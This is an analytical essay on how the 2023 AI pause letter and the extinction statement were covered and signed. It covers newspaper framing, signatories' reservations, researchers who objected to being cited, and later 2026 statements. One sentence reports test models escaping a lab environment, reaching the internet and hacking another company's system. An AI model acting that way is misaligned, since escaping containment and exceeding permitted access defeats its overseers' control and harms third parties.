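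Evidence about lawmakers is mostly anecdotal. By late 2023 the question of existential risk had reached the White House and Downing Street, according to *Big bang, low bar*, an essay answering a Nature editorial that made the distraction claim. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. The warning shows that at least some lawmakers were alert to the danger of distraction, but not how they spent their time.

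#### What newspapers printed

Studies of news text give more direct evidence of editors' choices. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that 18 popular free news sites published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Björklund was an early critic of the pause letter, so she was not a neutral observer. The team used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it.

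Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% by one reader's count, and from 31% to 67.5% by the other's. Vague threats roughly doubled, to about 30% of the sentences. But sentences about specific dangers such as fraud, abuse and exam cheating also became more common, and seem to account for about half or more of the rise.

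Coverage of concrete and vague dangers grew together, which does not fit a simple version of the distraction claim. But the study ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement appeared, and leaves out newspapers with paywalls, including the New York Times. It also cannot separate the pause letter's effect from ChatGPT's, or show how much more coverage bias and labour abuses would have received if neither document had existed.

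João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less plain hype than critics had assumed. Journalists more often wrote as if AI's arrival was inevitable and only its course was uncertain, and they often compared it to nuclear weapons. Magalhães argued that this coverage still served the big companies and that newspapers should have given more space to people who opposed the technology outright. The pause letter doesn't fit this pattern well, since its main point was that people could stop AI development.

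### Claims of exaggeration, three years later

Several critics quoted in 2023 also made claims about what AI could do. In June, Wong wrote that GPT-4 had improved on its predecessors "only incrementally" and that the AI apocalypse "remains science fiction". Whittaker told him that there were no "fundamental step changes in how these systems work". Vice had reported in March that Narayanan called FLI's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control "nonsense", but it also quoted him calling them "valid long-term concerns".

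The sceptical remarks were fair descriptions of GPT-4 but a poor guide to what followed. By mid-2026 Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own AI tool, according to the programmer Simon Willison. That July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's internal system, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported.

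None of this settles whether AI could cause extinction. A capable system could still be safe, and the risk depends on what such systems would try to do, whether people can keep control of them, and how well societies can defend themselves. The argument about motive also remains open, because people can use accurate claims as advertising.

### Two later statements

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Alina Maria Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the first to sign, and that both companies endorsed the letter.

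The employees offered an answer to Bender's question, writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Krueger had similarly told the Canadian committee that the executives were scared and wanted something to "defuse the race". The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), who copied the list of signatories on the first day as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, counted 267 anonymous names among the 1,134. People who hide their names are not seeking publicity for themselves. Endorsement was easy for the companies, however, because it committed them to nothing and left the next step to Washington.

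In November, CAIS, which had published Amodei's signature in 2023, led *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", which is close to the advertising charge of 2023. Hendrycks had told Wong in 2023 that the executives' signatures could be a sign of genuine concern. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported that he now warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Those words describe self-deception more than lying, so even Hendrycks was not saying that Amodei had never meant the warning.

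The November statement makes it hard to believe that CAIS was ever a front for the labs. It is weaker evidence about why Amodei signed in 2023, because two of CAIS's main complaints are about Anthropic's later conduct, namely its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause and the way it pitched itself to investors. Anthropic had defended its record that September, after a researcher resigned over the risk of extinction, telling City AM that it had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" (*Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

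CAIS also wanted publicity. It released the statement the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised more than $81 billion according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some signatories also had AI businesses, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI, so a reporter could have asked the same questions about them that others had asked about Musk in 2023.

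## Signatories and cited researchers who objected to the framing

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, signed the extinction statement and was surprised by the news coverage. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, published two days after the statement, he quoted the New York Times and BBC headlines and wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it was a danger similar to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had thought the statement meant the same.

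Schneier blamed himself more than the reporters. He said he should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparisons. He had seen AI listed with pandemics and nuclear weapons, thought all three belonged "in the same bucket", and decided that giving AI as much effort as future pandemics was "a really low bar". He also said he should learn not to sign group statements.

A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Statement on AI Extinction* called Schneier's post "something like a retraction". That is about right, although he did not ask CAIS to remove his name and still thought people should worry about catastrophic risks from AI and robotics. His doubts about extinction weren't new. He quoted his 2018 book, which called fear of AI "more a mirror of our own society" than a sign of the future.

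### What the sentence commits a signatory to

The extinction statement begins with "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", which assumes that the risk exists, since nobody can mitigate a risk that doesn't. Linguists call this a presupposition, and one test for it is whether the assumption survives when the sentence is denied. Someone who replies that mitigating the risk should *not* be a global priority has still accepted that there is a risk. Schneier's view is therefore incompatible with the statement he signed, however one reads the rest.

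The AI Extinction Statement recommends treating the reduction of this risk as "a global priority", one among several. The word "alongside" likewise compares it with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. The signatories did not give a probability or a date, or say how extinction might happen. Somebody who thought extinction was nearly certain could sign, and so could somebody who put the chance at one in a hundred, because a small chance of everyone dying may deserve as much effort as a larger chance of a lesser disaster.

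The wording may help explain Schneier's slip. Most people think a pandemic or a nuclear war would be terrible but that humanity would survive it. The statement places extinction beside these two dangers, so a quick reader could easily think it was about catastrophe in general.

### How reporters paraphrased it

The two headlines that surprised Schneier were accurate. Roose's was "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and the words in quotation marks are in the statement. He was more cautious in his first sentence, where he described AI that "might one day" pose an existential threat. The BBC's headline, *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, is also fair, because a risk of extinction means that extinction could happen. The BBC wrote of "dozens" of supporters when there were more than 350, and neither headline mentioned the statement's call to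 make reducing the risk a priority. But neither newsroom attributed to Schneier a belief that was not in the statement he signed.

Other newsrooms kept the recommendation. The Guardian's headline for a story by Abdul (2023), *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts*, nearly repeats the statement. The Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction*, which used copy from the PA news agency, reported that experts wanted the risks treated "with the same urgency as nuclear war". This is also a good paraphrase, since urgency is close to priority.

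Most of the errors came from the comparison with nuclear war. The Spokesman-Review, a regional newspaper, ran a Washington Post story under the headline *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). "On par" made the statement's comparison of priorities read as a comparison of dangers. The story also quoted Tim Wu, a former White House technology adviser, who did not think AI's harms had yet been "shown to be like nuclear technology". Wu had given the interview the week before, so he wasn't responding to the statement, but the headline made him seem to be rebutting its signatories on a point they had not made.

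The Daily Mail had a similar problem. The subheading of Allen's *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’* was "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'". British newspapers often put single quotation marks around a paraphrase, but many readers will have assumed that the signatories had used those words. The sentence they actually signed appears further down the story. Vice compared the risks by likelihood, which is a more specific mistake than "on par".

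Some reporters added their own claims. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opens by saying the experts warned that AI models "could soon be smarter and more powerful than us" and that it is time to impose limits on them. The statement mentions neither a timeline nor limits. The Spokesman-Review's story described a growing faction in AI that feared a scenario in which the technology "grows sentient and attempts to destroy humans". The statement does not mention sentience, and people can fear a very capable system with the wrong goals whether or not it is conscious.

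#### The organiser's own headline

The Center for AI Safety made the same mistake as the "on par" headlines when it announced in its press release that top AI scientists were warning of a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". The natural reading is that the two risks are about equally large, which the signatories had not claimed. Further down in the release, Dan Hendrycks was faithful to the statement, asking for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, but a reporter on deadline was more likely to remember the headline.

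CAIS also exaggerated in the press release when it described its coalition of signatories as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. A list of names can show that many experts are worried, but whether they are right depends on their arguments.

CAIS therefore shares the blame for stories that compared the sizes of the two risks, although the wording alone doesn't show which reporters copied the release and which made the same mistake independently. The release did not include the additions about sentience, timing and limits, or Vice's claim about equal likelihood. CAIS's version was still in use in January 2026, when ControlAI's campaign page *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk* described the risk as "on par with nuclear war" directly above the one-sentence statement, which does not make that claim.

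Many reporters wrongly described the statement as saying that the risk from AI is "on par with nuclear war," but that is close to what Schneier thought he was signing. He objected to the part about extinction, which the coverage had reported accurately.

### Why people signed the pause letter

The pause letter was much longer than the extinction statement and gave signatories more to disagree with. Peter Stone, Emad Mostaque and Gary Marcus all expressed reservations in public. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports what less famous signatories thought. Struckman and Kupiec, both students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of them in interviews.

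Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Some also disliked the letter's text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

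Several respondents wanted a pause, whether or not they expected one. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "particularly wise" to step back and give everybody a chance to breathe. Another struggled to think of a time in history when a six-month cooling-off period would not have improved the adoption of a technology.

The respondents all believed that AI development was moving too fast and that somebody should say so publicly. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators because he thought they, unlike a thousand signatures, could make a difference. Baeza-Yates signed because the letter's main signatories, the famous names that dominated the March headlines, gave it "a potential for public impact".

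Their fears were also broader than the coverage suggested. Most interviewees mentioned lost jobs. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, and Camilo Rojas of MIT worried about people forming bonds with chatbots sold as "coaches". Phillip Isola, also of MIT, was most worried about weapons and an arms race between countries. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poorer countries, who look at traumatising material for low pay and without psychological support. Critics had accused the letter's supporters of neglecting this kind of present harm. But at least one interviewee, the programmer James Koppel, was worried mainly about existential risk. He thought even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

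#### How much the study can prove

Struckman and Kupiec concluded that a large majority of respondents did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenarios. This finding needs the most caution because the questionnaires in their appendix include no question about whether AI could cause extinction. They include questions about whether a moratorium was necessary, whether human-level AI was likely within a lifetime, and whether misaligned AI was a greater concern than malicious use. The finding must therefore depend on interviews and written comments, and the main text does not give a count.

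A researcher who spends an interview on present harms may also be worried about extinction. Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, spoke to the students about propaganda, public trust and careless engineering. About a month later his name was on the extinction statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's list.

The students wrote the paper for a course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and they acknowledged its "unabashed sampling bias". About a quarter of the people they contacted contributed, and people with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain themselves. The early signatories were often researchers whom FLI had approached personally, so they may not resemble the thousands who signed later. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, after weeks of public criticism, so some signatories may have remembered their reasons as more defensible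 than they were.

However, the respondents reviewed and approved how the students represented them, a check that news interviews rarely include. The study is good evidence that some early signatories disagreed with much of the letter, but weak evidence of how many did.

### Researchers whom FLI cited

Other researchers had not signed the pause letter but were cited in its first footnote. The Future of Life Institute opened the letter by warning that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could seriously endanger society, and cited "extensive research" in support. The footnote lists twelve works, including a book by Max Tegmark and another by Stuart Russell, both of whom were closely involved with the letter. The first work listed is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They use "stochastic parrot"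 to mean a language model that strings likely words together without understanding them.

The four responded on 31 March. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They were "dismayed" by the number of computing professionals involved, according to an extract shared by Axbom (2023). Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

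Reuters covered the dispute the same day under a headline in which AI experts "disown" the campaign, a slightly misleading word because the researchers had never joined it. The four experts who objected in the story had written two of the twelve cited works between them. Reuters also quoted Bender calling some of the letter's claims "unhinged". On Twitter, she had applied that word to the questions about jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control, but had welcomed the question about propaganda. Fox Business had the harsher headline but, unlike Reuters, reported that the authors agreed with part of the letter.

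Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different objection. She had co-written a paper on current and near-term AI as a possible "existential risk factor", and argued that the AI systems already in use could worsen decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other threats. FLI had cited her in support of a sentence about systems with human-competitive intelligence, but she told Reuters that AI could make those dangers worse without ever matching human intelligence.

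Tegmark replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the letter or everything else FLI thinks. That distinction is reasonable, but by that standard FLI should not have included the first citation. The sentence it was attached to describes AI with "human-competitive intelligence", which the Stochastic Parrots authors called imagined. They accepted that language models posed serious risks but rejected this description of the models.

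Tegmark's standard is also stricter than the usual one. Scholars normally cite a work for the evidence it contains, whether or not its authors would agree with the sentence citing it. FLI has a better defence under the usual standard, because both disputed papers contain arguments that AI can cause serious harm. But FLI put several claims into one sentence and twelve works into one footnote, so readers could not tell which work supported which claim. It could have cited the Stochastic Parrots paper for the dangers of language models and Dori-Hacohen's for the effects of current AI on other global threats.

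Hendrycks, whose work was also cited in the footnote, stood by the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider "black swan" events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. A headline about "AI experts" therefore did not describe all the experts FLI had cited.

### What a signature means

People who sign a text are responsible for its plain meaning, including its assumptions, because otherwise readers could learn nothing from a signature. The statement Schneier signed was only 22 words long, and he accepted that he had read it badly. Journalists were entitled to report that he had joined a warning about extinction.

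The pause letter is a harder case, because its more than a thousand signatories are unlikely to have all agreed with every line of a 590-word text. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed, told Struckman and Kupiec that he weighed it up and that "on average" it matched his beliefs. That is a sensible way to treat the details, but the pause was the main request and appeared in the title. Baeza-Yates thought it was the wrong request and still helped FLI make it, so a newspaper could fairly count him among its supporters as long as it didn't claim to know his reasons.

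Researchers who appeared only in the letter's footnotes had not endorsed the letter. FLI was responsible for representing their work correctly, and reporters needed to ask the researchers before treating the citations as evidence of support.

Organisers have an incentive to leave signatories' differences unmentioned. A commenter on the *Statement on AI Extinction* thread observed that the statement could attract such an impressive list of names only because it didn't say much. That brevity also makes it a poor guide to what any one signatory believes. KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* handled this well, telling readers in one sentence that the signatories might disagree about the most likely risks and the best solutions.

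Before attributing a belief to hundreds of signatories, a reporter could call five or six of them, including some lesser-known ones. The reporter could ask whether they had read the final text, which part they would cut, how likely they thought the danger was and over what period, and whether they wanted the demand met or only hoped to draw attention. If Schneier had answered those questions on 30 May, readers could have learned of his doubts when they learned he had signed.
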